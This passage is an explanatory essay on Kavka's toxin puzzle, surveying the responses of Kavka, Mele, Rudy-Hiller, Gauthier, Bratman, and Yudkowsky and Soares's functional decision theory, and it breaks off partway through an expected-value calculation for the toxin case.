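# Kavka's toxin puzzle and its use in decision-theory arguments for AI

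## The offer, and why the intention is hard to form

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about whether a rational person can intend to do something that she knows she will have no reason to do when the time comes. Gregory Kavka set it out in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), and it has since become a standard case in the philosophy of action, which studies what intentions are and how they lead to conduct. Decision theorists and some writers on artificial intelligence also use it because it separates the value of having a plan from the value of carrying it out.

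Intending to do something here means being settled on doing it, not merely wanting to do it or predicting that one will. Someone can predict that she will oversleep without intending to, or want a cigarette without intending to smoke one.

### The billionaire's terms

An eccentric billionaire places a vial of toxin in front of a woman. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day, but it would not threaten her life or have lasting effects. The billionaire offers to pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that it works. If it detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking. She is then free to change her mind, and she keeps the money even if she never drinks the toxin.

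In Kavka's telling, the recipient signs gladly and then begins to worry. She had planned to take the money and not drink the toxin, but if that is still her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. So she resigns herself to drinking, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Then she realizes that drinking cannot affect whether she gets the money, because by the afternoon it will either be in her account or not. She considers forming the intention tonight and dropping it in the morning, but this fails too, because someone who plans to change her mind tomorrow is not settled on drinking and at most intends to have the intention to drink.

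Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, proposes a precommitment, which is a step taken now that fixes a later choice or attaches a penalty to changing it. Ulysses made one when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely. She could sign a contract that gives everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink, or hire someone to kill her if she doesn't. But the billionaire's terms rule out such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of the rare people who never release themselves from such promises, and she is not. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink.

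### The payoffs

Kavka does not say how much the recipient would pay to avoid the illness. Suppose the amount is $10,000. The two days can go in four ways.

| | Drinks in the afternoon | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends at midnight** | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Does not intend at midnight** | −$10,000 | $0 |

In the afternoon, she is choosing between $990,000 and $1,000,000 if the money came, and between a loss of $10,000 and nothing if it did not. Not drinking is better by $10,000 in both cases, so she does not need to know whether the money came. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act one expects to have the best causal effects, supports the same choice, since by then drinking can only cause a day of illness.

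She can already do this arithmetic at midnight. She expects to be rational the next afternoon and to remember the terms, so she expects to find $10,000 worth of reason against drinking and none in favour. She therefore expects not to drink. This means she is not settled on drinking, so the scanner finds no intention and she ends up with $0.

This conclusion is uncomfortable because a person who intended to drink and then drank would be $990,000 better off. If the recipient could settle tonight what she will do after being paid, and drinking were the only way to get paid, she would choose to drink. Tomorrow, with the money in hand, she would prefer not to. She lacks dynamic consistency, which means choosing, when the time comes, what one would earlier have chosen for that situation.

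In the table, intending to drink also comes out ahead, by a million dollars whether or not the agent later drinks. A follower of CDT should therefore form the intention at midnight if she can do so as she would perform any other act, but the payoffs don't show whether she can. Wapner (2024) ran into a version of this difficulty in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*. He built a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action and concluded that the course it recommends is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

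Kavka's recipient also hopes that drinking might benefit her indirectly. She remembers Newcomb's problem, in which a person chooses between taking one box and taking two, and a reliable predictor has already filled one box only if it predicted that the person would leave the other. People who take only that box tend to find it full, although taking it does not fill it. She hopes to find a similar pattern here, in which past recipients won the million if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before (or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers). The scanner also detects a state she is in at midnight and does not predict what she will do in the afternoon, though some later writers treat it as a predictor.

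### What Kavka concluded

Kavka concludes from the recipient's difficulty that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons to act, meaning features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. If an intention were an inner performance or a self-command, she would only have to watch the clock and perform or command at midnight. She would also have no trouble if intentions were simply decisions and decisions were wholly under her control. The million dollars does not give her a reason to drink, because it would come from the intention, and drinking plays no part in producing it.

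It follows that intentions are only partly voluntary, and Kavka compares them with beliefs. Suppose the billionaire had instead offered a million dollars for believing, at midnight, that the vial is empty when it is visibly full. The recipient would have a strong motive to believe this but no evidence for it. In Kavka's view, reasons for action constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe. The comparison helps to explain why a larger prize wouldn't help. Raising it to a billion dollars improves the top row of the table but doesn't change the afternoon's $10,000.

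Kavka also concludes that the benefits of having an intention, which are reasons for intending, can conflict with the reasons for acting on it. The two kinds of reason usually agree. Intending to see the dentist, for example, is useful mainly because it gets one to the dentist. In the toxin case they conflict, with a million dollars in favour of the intention and $10,000 against the act. We tend to judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two standards give opposite answers. Kavka writes that the recipient must then fall short in one of three ways. She may act rationally in the afternoon but lack an intention that would have benefited her. She may have the intention and drink, which goes against her reasons for acting, although the philosopher David Gauthier later argued that drinking would be rational. Or she may come to believe,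 falsely, that the money depends on her drinking.

### From nuclear threats to a vial

The puzzle came out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier article on nuclear deterrence, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). The article describes a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N fears that its rival would see through a bluff, so it must intend to carry out the threat. It also recognises that retaliating after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people, and that it would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold back. The intention's benefit comes from its influence on the rival, whether or not anyone ever fires a missile. Kavka called such results the "autonomous effects" of an intention.

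Kavka argued that forming the intention to retaliate could be right in these circumstances even though retaliating would be wrong. He also argued that a rational and morally good leader could not form it. A leader who sees that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive but is still disposed to retaliate is either not good or not rational. A rational and good leader could get the intention only by becoming a different sort of person, for instance through re-education that left them preferring revenge to the lives of the innocent. Kavka compared this self-corruption with two devices that strategists had already discussed: handing control of the weapons to people known to be eager for revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

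N's intention is conditional: to retaliate *if* the rival attacks. A successful threat prevents the attack, so a leader who forms the intention can reasonably hope never to face the choice. One could defend the intention as a gamble that accepts a small risk of doing something terrible in order to make war much less likely. One could also suspect that the difficulty arises only with threats, or only because the threatened act is so horrible. None of this applies to the toxin offer. The recipient will certainly face the choice tomorrow afternoon, whether or not her intention has earned her the money, and drinking the toxin hurts nobody else, so she has no moral reason to refuse. If she still cannot form the intention, the most likely explanation is the gap between reasons for intending and reasons for acting, which the two cases share.

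### Could anyone win the money?

All this assumes that the recipient would fail the scan. Kavka wrote that one cannot form the intention, or at least has extreme difficulty doing so, and he left the end of the story open. Some experimental work challenges his view. *Toxic intentions* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2024) reports three experiments based on the puzzle and concludes that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason to act, and that people regard intentions as being as voluntary as decisions. *Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri) describes related research in which participants denied that a man had good reason to drink a toxic chemical but still judged that he voluntarily intended to drink it.

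Such judgments depend on how the question is worded. In one experiment, Buckwalter and colleagues told participants about a physicist who announces that she will solve a proof she believes to be impossible. Asked whether she does or does not intend to solve it, 94 percent said that she does. When the options were that she "actually does intend" to or "is only telling herself she intends" to, the figure fell to 46 percent, though in a further experiment people attributed real intentions when they had stronger evidence from the agent's behaviour. The scanner has to detect this same difference between intending and telling oneself that one intends. Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues report six experiments in which people thought that others can use reasoning, but cannot override it, when forming beliefs, desires and intentions, which is closer to Kavka's picture. Surveys can show only what people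 are willing to call an intention, while the recipient of the offer has to form one.

Alfred Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, tried instead to construct an agent who could win. He made the test harder by requiring the agent to be convinced at midnight that he will have no reason to drink. This excludes people who are strongly committed to honouring their intentions, since that commitment would give them a reason to drink.

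Mele's example of someone who wins the prize is Ted, who drinks every toxin near him. At first he mistook them for water or iced tea, and when he grew careful he began drinking them in his sleep. He eventually learned that an evil genius was determined to make him swallow any non-fatal liquid toxin in his vicinity, unless he was going to drink it intentionally anyway. The right-hand column of the table therefore doesn't apply to Ted, because he will drink the toxin whatever he intends. He gets $990,000 if he intends to drink it and loses $10,000 if he does not intend to. Anyone else would be tempted to drop the intention in the afternoon, but Ted would save nothing by doing so. He also never loses an intention except by deliberately abandoning it. So at midnight he is able to settle on stirring the toxin into a milk shake and drinking it, even though he knows he has no reason to do so.

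Many philosophers, including Donald Davidson, hold that people act intentionally only when they act for a reason. If that is true, Ted cannot drink intentionally, and if he knows it, he can hardly intend to. Mele answers that the principle fails in a narrow range of cases, where someone will do a thing whatever he intends and can choose only how he does it. Just as people who face two equally good options can pick one by tossing a coin, Ted can pick between drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally, and the million dollars can settle his choice.

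If Ted is possible, then not every intention rests on reasons for the intended act, and Kavka's explanation is too strong. Mele proposes instead that one cannot intend to do something one is convinced one will not even try to do. The ordinary recipient sees that she will have no reason to drink, concludes that she will not try, and so cannot intend to drink. Ted never reaches that conclusion. The amendment is modest, and Mele grants that having to invent someone so strange shows how closely reasons and intentions are normally tied. Kavka suggested a less fanciful case to him, in which a president is convinced that after a nuclear attack the surviving generals would retaliate whatever orders they received. Such a president could rationally intend to retaliate, because the retaliation would happen anyway.

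Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but thinks that Mele's explanation leaves out why the ordinary recipient is so sure that she will not try. She is sure because nothing she can foresee would move her to. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which explain it by identifying what moved the agent. People often intend things that they do not think justified, as when someone knowingly gives in to temptation, so intending cannot depend on expecting a normative reason. He proposes that people cannot intend an act if they believe they will have no motivating reason to explain doing it intentionally. Ted will have an odd motivating reason, which is that he has formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it.

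To show that this does not depend on evil geniuses, Rudy-Hiller describes Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and feels during a dull talk that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control, and so intends something that would have happened anyway.

The proposal explains more than Mele's, but it makes winning look less impossible than its author suggests. Rudy-Hiller allows that ordinary people sometimes act from sheer wilfulness, doing something merely because they have formed the intention to do it. A recipient who knew she was like this could foresee a motive for drinking, so his principle would not prevent her from winning the money. The usual recipient fails because she expects that, with the vial in front of her, the $10,000 will motivate her and the mere fact that she intended to drink will not. That is a fact about her character,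 and Kavka had to make a similar stipulation, that she does not habitually keep every promise she makes to herself.

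## Whether having the intention makes it rational to drink

Kavka argues that the person offered the money cannot intend to drink the toxin because she expects to have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes. David Gauthier agrees that she can intend to drink only if she expects drinking to be rational, but he argues that it would be. If he is right, she can win the money by forming the intention, and she should then drink. Michael Bratman, known for his theory of planning, also believes that people sometimes have reason to stick to a plan they would now rather drop, but he thinks she should not drink.

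### The two farmers

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Two neighbours, here called Ruth and Tom, would each do better by harvesting together than alone. Ruth's crops ripen a week before Tom's, and Tom will help her if he expects her to help him in return. Once her crops are in, helping him would take work and gain her nothing. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so her reputation no longer matters, and she has no particular affection for Tom. If she considers only what would make her life go best from then on, she will not help. Tom can see this, so he doesn't help her, and they both harvest alone.

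Ruth would do better if she could sincerely assure Tom that she will return his help. A false assurance would not work, because she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity. But she cannot sincerely assure him that she will do something she expects to have sufficient reason not to do. Like the toxin recipient, she would benefit from the commitment before having to carry it out. Gauthier sets aside any moral obligation Ruth would have to help Tom and asks only what is rational for someone whose aim is that her life go as well as possible.

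Gauthier rejects the claim that Ruth is already doing as well as a rational person can, because he does not think being rational limits what someone is able to do, as being weak or clumsy would. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her on the basis of her reasons. If acting on those reasons regularly makes her life go worse than it could, he suspects she has misidentified them.

He therefore proposes to assess ways of deliberating rather than individual acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. Someone whose way of deliberating leads her to keep her sincere assurances gives something up each time she keeps one, but she can give assurances that other people believe. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it, even if another act would have better consequences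 from then on.

For Gauthier, a sincere commitment removes some of the agent's later options. He calls an act "intentionally compatible" with what someone did earlier if she could have done the earlier things while consciously intending this act. A person who has bought a plane ticket to Boston may stay home, since she could have bought it with no intention of using it. Ruth could not have given Tom a sincere assurance while intending to break it, so once she has given it, refusing to help is no longer an option for her. She should choose whichever of the remaining acts will make her life go best.

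As it stands, this rule would bind people to foolish promises. Someone might promise to meet an acquaintance tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier considers exempting every commitment that was irrational to make, but this would excuse too much. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something she should have known the seller would sell for $50. She could take the object and then refuse to pay because her offer was irrational, and sellers who knew this about her would not deal with her. Gauthier settles on the proviso that a commitment binds someone only if keeping it leaves her no worse off than if she had never made it. Under this proviso, the buyer should pay if the object is worth $100 to her, and the person with the interview may break her promise.

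### Why Gauthier says to drink

Not drinking is incompatible with the intention the recipient formed at midnight. Drinking leaves her $990,000 better off than if she had never formed that intention, so the proviso is satisfied and she should drink. If the billionaire had failed to pay, drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had never formed the intention, and she could pour the toxin away. She can work this out before midnight, so she can expect drinking to be rational and can therefore intend to do it.

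Gauthier knows that some readers will think his view mad, so he offers a comparison. Suppose that just before midnight the recipient could have herself strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. Kavka's terms forbid such devices, but Gauthier imagines a donor who would accept this one as evidence of her intention. She would have a miserable night followed by a day of illness, but a million dollars would be worth it. If the illness were as bad for her as losing $10,000, and the night as bad as losing another $5,000, she would come out $985,000 ahead. If she simply made up her mind to drink and then drank, she would avoid the miserable night and come out $990,000 ahead. Gauthier concludes that this must be rational too, since it is a better way to get the same million.

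The couch example shows that the money is worth the illness. But the person on the couch no longer has a choice, so the example does not show that someone who is free to refuse in the morning should drink. Gauthier anticipates this reply. He imagines an objector who grants that making up one's mind to drink is best, if one can do it, but insists that drinking is still irrational. On that view, the recipient has to get around her own rationality to receive the money. Gauthier takes this as evidence that the objector misunderstands rationality.

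Gauthier kept his verdict in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), as the philosopher Ken Levy reports in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009). In a passage Levy quotes, Gauthier adds that the benefits of believing one has reason to drink do not affect whether the belief is true. So the recipient cannot form the intention by reflecting on how much she would gain from that belief. She needs an actual reason to drink, and Gauthier thinks the benefits of the intention provide one.

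Threats are harder for him to accommodate. Suppose Ruth and Tom share the upkeep of a lane, and Tom plans to stop contributing because he knows she needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it decay if he stops. Someone whose assurance works has already benefited from it when the time comes to keep it, but a threat that works never has to be carried out. Ruth therefore faces the choice only if her threat has failed, and letting the lane decay would then leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat. Under the proviso she should not do it, and because she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely threaten it.

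This result conflicted with Gauthier's own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He recovers part of that defence by considering policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But the benefits of a policy could never make up for carrying out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. He concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail.

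### Whether it can be rational to become irrational

Gauthier's objector argues that Ruth could also get the harvest in by convincing herself, falsely, that she will have sufficient reason to help Tom. Acquiring this belief would be rational because it would let her give a sincere assurance, but helping him would still be irrational. Gauthier suggests that the philosopher Derek Parfit may hold a view like this.

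The objector draws a comparison with belief. A false belief can be useful, but its usefulness doesn't make it true. Similarly, a disposition to keep costly commitments might be useful without making it rational to keep them. Gauthier replies that actions have no standard that corresponds to truth. We deliberate to make our lives go well, he argues, and what matters for that purpose is the whole effect of deliberating in a particular way. He grants that the objector's view is consistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an available alternative does not.

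The complaint is weaker than it looks, because Gauthier's account is also self-defeating in some cases. Suppose Ruth's life will be worth 5 if she and Tom each harvest alone. If they help each other, it has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 0. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so she would like to promise it unconditionally. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave her with 0 instead of 5, and the proviso will release her. She therefore can't sincerely make the unconditional promise that Tom requires. A general policy of giving such assurances may solve this problem, but an agent still can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, even when making one would be her best prospect. Gauthier admits that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will go best as judged from every point in time. He can claim to have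 reduced the problem but not to have removed it, which makes his advantage less decisive.

Levy argues that Gauthier never rules out rational irrationality, in which a rational course of action includes an irrational step. According to Gauthier, intending to drink and then drinking is a rational course of action because its outcome is better than that of never intending to drink. Levy applies the same standard to the act of drinking, which is irrational because its outcome is worse than that of not drinking, by $10,000 in our example. To avoid this result, Gauthier would have to show that each step in a rational course of action is also rational, and Levy finds no argument for that.

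Gauthier's best reply is that acts and courses of action can be judged by different standards. He judges an act by the way of deliberating that selects it, and he judges that way of deliberating by its effects. Levy assumes that we should also judge the act by its own effects, which Gauthier has already denied. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but Levy can still ask why the recipient, with the money already in the bank, should care which way of deliberating led to it. Gauthier can only repeat that other accounts make rationality more self-defeating than his does.

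Levy also considers whether the intention might count as a promise that the recipient has made to herself. He answers that she made it purely to get rich, so breaking it would not be morally wrong. At most she has a practical obligation to serve her own interests, and now that she has the money, she serves them better by not drinking. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) is more hopeful about such promises and connects them with what the psychologist George Ainslie called "private side bets", in which people stake something of their own on keeping a resolution. If breaking this promise would make it harder for the recipient to rely on her later resolutions, she would have something to weigh against the illness. That might help some people to win, but it works by giving drinking a new benefit, so it does not show that the intention alone makes drinking rational.

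In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises the connection that Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen, who also thinks the recipient should drink, draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Ted, the toxin drinker in Mele's earlier paper, gives some reason to doubt that connection, since he can rationally intend to drink although he has no reason to drink. Gauthier could reply that Ted loses nothing by keeping to the plan, because he will swallow the toxin anyway, whereas an ordinary recipient who kept to it would be ill for a day. Ted's success does not show that an ordinary recipient could form the intention while expecting that acting on it would be irrational.

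### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman points out that we make plans because we have limited time for reasoning and can coordinate our activities only if we can predict what we will do. Plans would be little use if we reasoned from scratch whenever we had to act. But a person remains in control of what she does when the time comes. Bratman asks when she should follow a plan that she would now prefer to abandon, given that nothing unexpected has happened.

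He accepts what he calls the linking principle, which says that an agent can rationally intend an act only if she does not expect to have better reason not to do it. Many theorists combine this with the view that what is rational depends on how the agent ranks her options when she acts. The result is sophisticated choice, in which an agent plans only what she predicts she will still prefer to do. Someone who chooses this way knows that she will prefer not to drink the toxin, so she does not form the intention. She could get the money only through precommitment, which would have drawbacks of its own.

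In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen proposes resolute choice as an alternative. A resolute chooser carries out the plan that was best when she adopted it, even when another act now looks better, unless she has learned something unexpected or her basic values have changed. She can intend to drink because she expects to follow through. McClennen describes the plan as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman objects that the earlier self is gone by the time the later self acts, so the earlier self cannot respond to whether the later self has kept her side of the bargain.

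Gauthier once held a similar view, that someone should carry out a threat or an assurance if it was reasonable when she made it, however badly it has turned out. The proviso in his 1994 paper makes his position more flexible. The proviso makes no difference in the toxin puzzle, because the recipient's plan has gone exactly as she hoped, and both Gauthier and McClennen say she should drink.

Bratman rejects sophisticated choice as a general rule because of cases like Ann's. Ann enjoys beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. After the first beer, she always prefers a second. Later in the evening, her original preference returns. If Ann is sophisticated, she cannot plan to stop at one, because she knows that she will want another. Bratman thinks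 that she can rationally make this plan and keep to it.

Resolute choice gives the answer Bratman wants for Ann, but it also implies that the recipient should drink the toxin. He thinks this neglects the fact that we act at a particular time and can affect only what comes after it. He wants a rule that supports Ann's plan but not the recipient's.

### The no-regret condition

Bratman's solution is a no-regret condition. Other things being equal, an agent has reason to keep to a plan she would now prefer to drop if, at the plan's end, she would be glad she kept to it and would regret having dropped it.

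Ann passes both parts of the test. If she stops at one beer, she will spend the evening reading and be glad she stopped. If she has a second, she will be sorry once the craving has passed. So she should stop at one, even though at the table she would rather have the second.

The recipient fails both parts. If she drinks, she will look back on a day of illness that gained her nothing. If she doesn't drink, she will have the million dollars and her health, and she will not wish that she had drunk. She should therefore drop the plan.

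Someone who has drunk the toxin might feel pleased, since she is $990,000 better off than before the offer. In his 2017 essay, Bratman specifies that the later reflection concerns the decision to drink, in light of what the agent knew when she made it. She knew then that the money was already hers and that drinking would not affect it, so she can regret drinking even if she is glad she formed the intention.

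Bratman also thinks a later point of view should matter because of how plans work when a person governs her own life over time. He argues that they connect her earlier and later selves somewhat as shared plans connect people who act together. A plan to resist temptation includes the time when one looks back on having resisted. By stopping at one beer, Ann acts in agreement with herself both before and after dinner. If the recipient drank, she would act in agreement with herself at midnight but not with herself after the illness.

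The test concerns what to do in the afternoon, but it also affects what the recipient can intend at midnight. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reads Bratman as recommending that she form the intention, collect the money and then not drink, and objects that she would be intending something she knows she won't do. But the linking principle rules out this combination. If she can foresee that she will have better reason not to drink, she can't rationally intend to drink, so on Bratman's view she doesn't get the million. Levy's reading, that Bratman is sympathetic to Kavka's argument, fits the principle better.

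In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Edward Hinchman (2017) asks why later regret should have the authority that Bratman's condition gives it. He also asks why a person's perspective when she acts should not settle what is rational for her then. At the table Ann sincerely prefers the second beer, and her view after dinner is only her view at another time. People can also foresee regrets that seem irrelevant. Someone who gives money to a friend in need may know that she will become more miserly with age and wish she had kept it. Bratman can say that other things are not equal in such a case, but then something besides regret must determine which later views count. Hinchman proposes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) that an intention is stable because the person trusts her earlier self, and that the relevant regret is regret at having trusted that self. This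 test is narrower than Bratman's, and it makes the authority of a later view depend on how the person relates to her earlier decision.

### The premise that divides them

Gauthier and Bratman reach different verdicts but agree on several points. According to MacIntosh's (2022) summary, Gauthier holds that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that it will be rational to do it, which is very close to Bratman's linking principle. Both also deny that a person should always do what she prefers at the moment of acting, and both allow her to drop a plan that has turned out badly.

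Gauthier and Bratman disagree about whether a benefit that the agent has already received from having an intention can be a reason to carry it out. Gauthier thinks it can, because he assesses the act as part of a way of deliberating that made the benefit possible. He writes that the recipient's reasons for drinking can derive from her reasons for forming the intention, "rather than the other way round." Bratman disagrees, although in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* he does defend habits of not reopening one's plans by appealing to their overall effects. He limits this defence to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a useful rule even where breaking it would clearly be better. For Bratman, drinking the toxin after receiving the money would be rule-worship.

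## Dynamic consistency and functional decision theory applied to the toxin

Gauthier and Bratman ask what a person has reason to do once she has a plan, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), asks what decision procedure she would want to have before she faced the problem. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He argues that an agent with a good procedure would not need precommitment in problems like Newcomb's, because she would choose on the spot whatever she would have bound herself to choose. The toxin recipient would gladly bind herself at midnight to drink, so the argument seems to apply to her.

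### When paying to bind oneself is a fault

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the first box always holds $1,000 and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. If a follower of CDT hears about the game before the predictor examines her, and can make resolutions she cannot reconsider, she will resolve to take only the second box, because the resolution causes the predictor to fill it. If she hears about the game after the predictor has left, she will take both boxes. She would therefore pay beforehand to stop herself from taking both.

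Yudkowsky adopts McClennen's point that such payments leave sophisticated choosers worse off than resolute ones. He thinks it is better still to reach the same decision whenever one considers the problem, and so not need resoluteness.

A causal theorist can reply that Ulysses binds himself because he expects the sirens to change what he wants, whereas the Newcomb player prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. She binds herself to influence the predictor, which she can no longer do after the predictor has gone. Only an early decision has this effect, so it is not inconsistent to decide differently at the two times.

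Yudkowsky answers that some problems are time-invariant, meaning that the outcome of taking a given action at a given time doesn't depend on when the person decided to take it. In such a problem, paying to decide early cannot improve on making the same decision later, and he counts a willingness to pay as dynamic inconsistency. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the predictor foresees spontaneous choices as reliably as binding resolutions, so people who decide at the last moment to take one box also get the million. A causal decision theorist may object that these people did nothing to cause the million to be there, whereas people who bound themselves in advance did. Yudkowsky thinks this objection explains the inconsistency but doesn't remove it.

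He makes the same complaint about evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go. In his Newcomb's Soda case, experimenters give each participant one of two sodas at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives a million dollars. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers receive nothing. Participants then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. Ninety percent of past participants who chose chocolate had drunk the million-dollar soda.

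When choosing an ice cream, a follower of EDT picks chocolate, because that choice is evidence that she drank the better soda. Before drinking the soda, she would rather commit to vanilla, since a commitment made that early is no evidence about a random assignment. But eating vanilla pays the same whenever she decides on it. She can say that the two decisions differ as evidence, just as the causal theorist says that they differ in their effects. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects her excuse should also reject the causal theorist's. He concedes that he has assumed, but not yet shown, that outcomes are the right test.

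Kavka's offer fails this test. Imagine two people who both drink the toxin in the afternoon. One decided to drink it before midnight, so the scanner detected her intention and she is $990,000 better off. The other didn't decide until lunch the next day, so she gets ill and receives no money. They took the same action at the same time, but their outcomes differ because of when they decided. Yudkowsky says that we cannot criticise people for paying to decide early when the timing matters in this way. The recipient lacks dynamic consistency in the ordinary sense, but his argument does not show that this is a fault in her. It would show this only if the scanner responded to what she will do in the afternoon, regardless of when she decides.

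### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop this approach into a general rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the best output for its decision procedure, counting everything that depends on that output. The procedure is the mathematical function that maps the agent's beliefs and goals to an action, which other systems could also compute or model.

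The theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two things are related in this way when both would differ if a procedure they share gave a different output. For example, two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 both display 7336. Neither affects the other, but if the sum were different, both displays would be different. Ordinary causation is a special case, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different. Coincidence is not subjunctive dependence, because if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

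FDT, CDT and EDT all recommend maximising expected value, written E(V). They differ in how the agent should imagine taking each option *a*.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | What changes with the option |
|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | E(V) given that act = *a* | Everything correlated with the act |
| **CDT** | E(V) given do(act = *a*) | Only what the act causes |
| **FDT** | E(V) given do(output = *a*) | Everything that depends on the procedure's output |

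The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that depend on it.

The smoking lesion problem shows how FDT differs from EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A follower of EDT won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT will, because the lesion does not depend on what they decide. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor works from a model of the player's decision procedure, so the prediction depends on what that procedure outputs. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a follower of FDT expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. She therefore takes one box and also smokes, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends.

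An agent who follows functional decision theory does better than followers of causal or evidential decision theory in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after Derek Parfit. The hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

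According to CDT, she should not pay after she reaches the city, because paying gains her nothing. The same is true under EDT, since she already knows she has been rescued and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Followers of either theory can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly say they will pay, and the driver leaves them there.

A follower of FDT pays the driver even though she can see that she is already in the city. She reasons that if her decision procedure's output were to refuse, the driver would probably have detected this and left her in the desert. Under FDT, she can use an observation to identify the situation her procedure is responding to, but she can't assume that she would have been in that situation whatever the procedure's output was.

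Followers of CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker would both bind themselves to pay if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also find it odd for a theory to recommend that its followers stop using it as soon as possible. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational people can be inconsistent over time. The argument from precommitment cannot settle much against them by itself, because they deny that the benefits of being bound give one a reason to act once those benefits are secure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the argument gets its force from the fact that people who pay tend to be rescued.

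FDT also has no general method for working out what else would be different if a procedure gave a different output for the same input. Logic determines the output, so a different one is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic philosophers have mostly not taken FDT seriously. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a journal, which rejected it, and that he thinks its account is wrong.

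### Three answers to the toxin

Yudkowsky and Soares never mention Kavka or the toxin, and Kavka is missing from the reference lists of both the 2010 and the 2017 paper, so applying FDT to the toxin means extending the theory beyond the cases in these two papers. The 2017 paper lists Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* and an article by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, both of which discuss the toxin, among earlier works with ideas reminiscent of FDT. Gauthier is not in the 2010 list. Two reference lists are not enough to establish how MIRI's researchers, who have also presented FDT elsewhere, for example in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), have treated the puzzle in general.

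Suppose the scanner's reading matches what the recipient does in the afternoon with probability *p*, and that her choice to drink or refuse doesn't depend on whether she is paid. If she drinks, she receives the million with probability *p* and always suffers the $10,000 illness. If she refuses, she receives the million only when the reading doesn't match.

- Drinking is worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $10,000.
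- Refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

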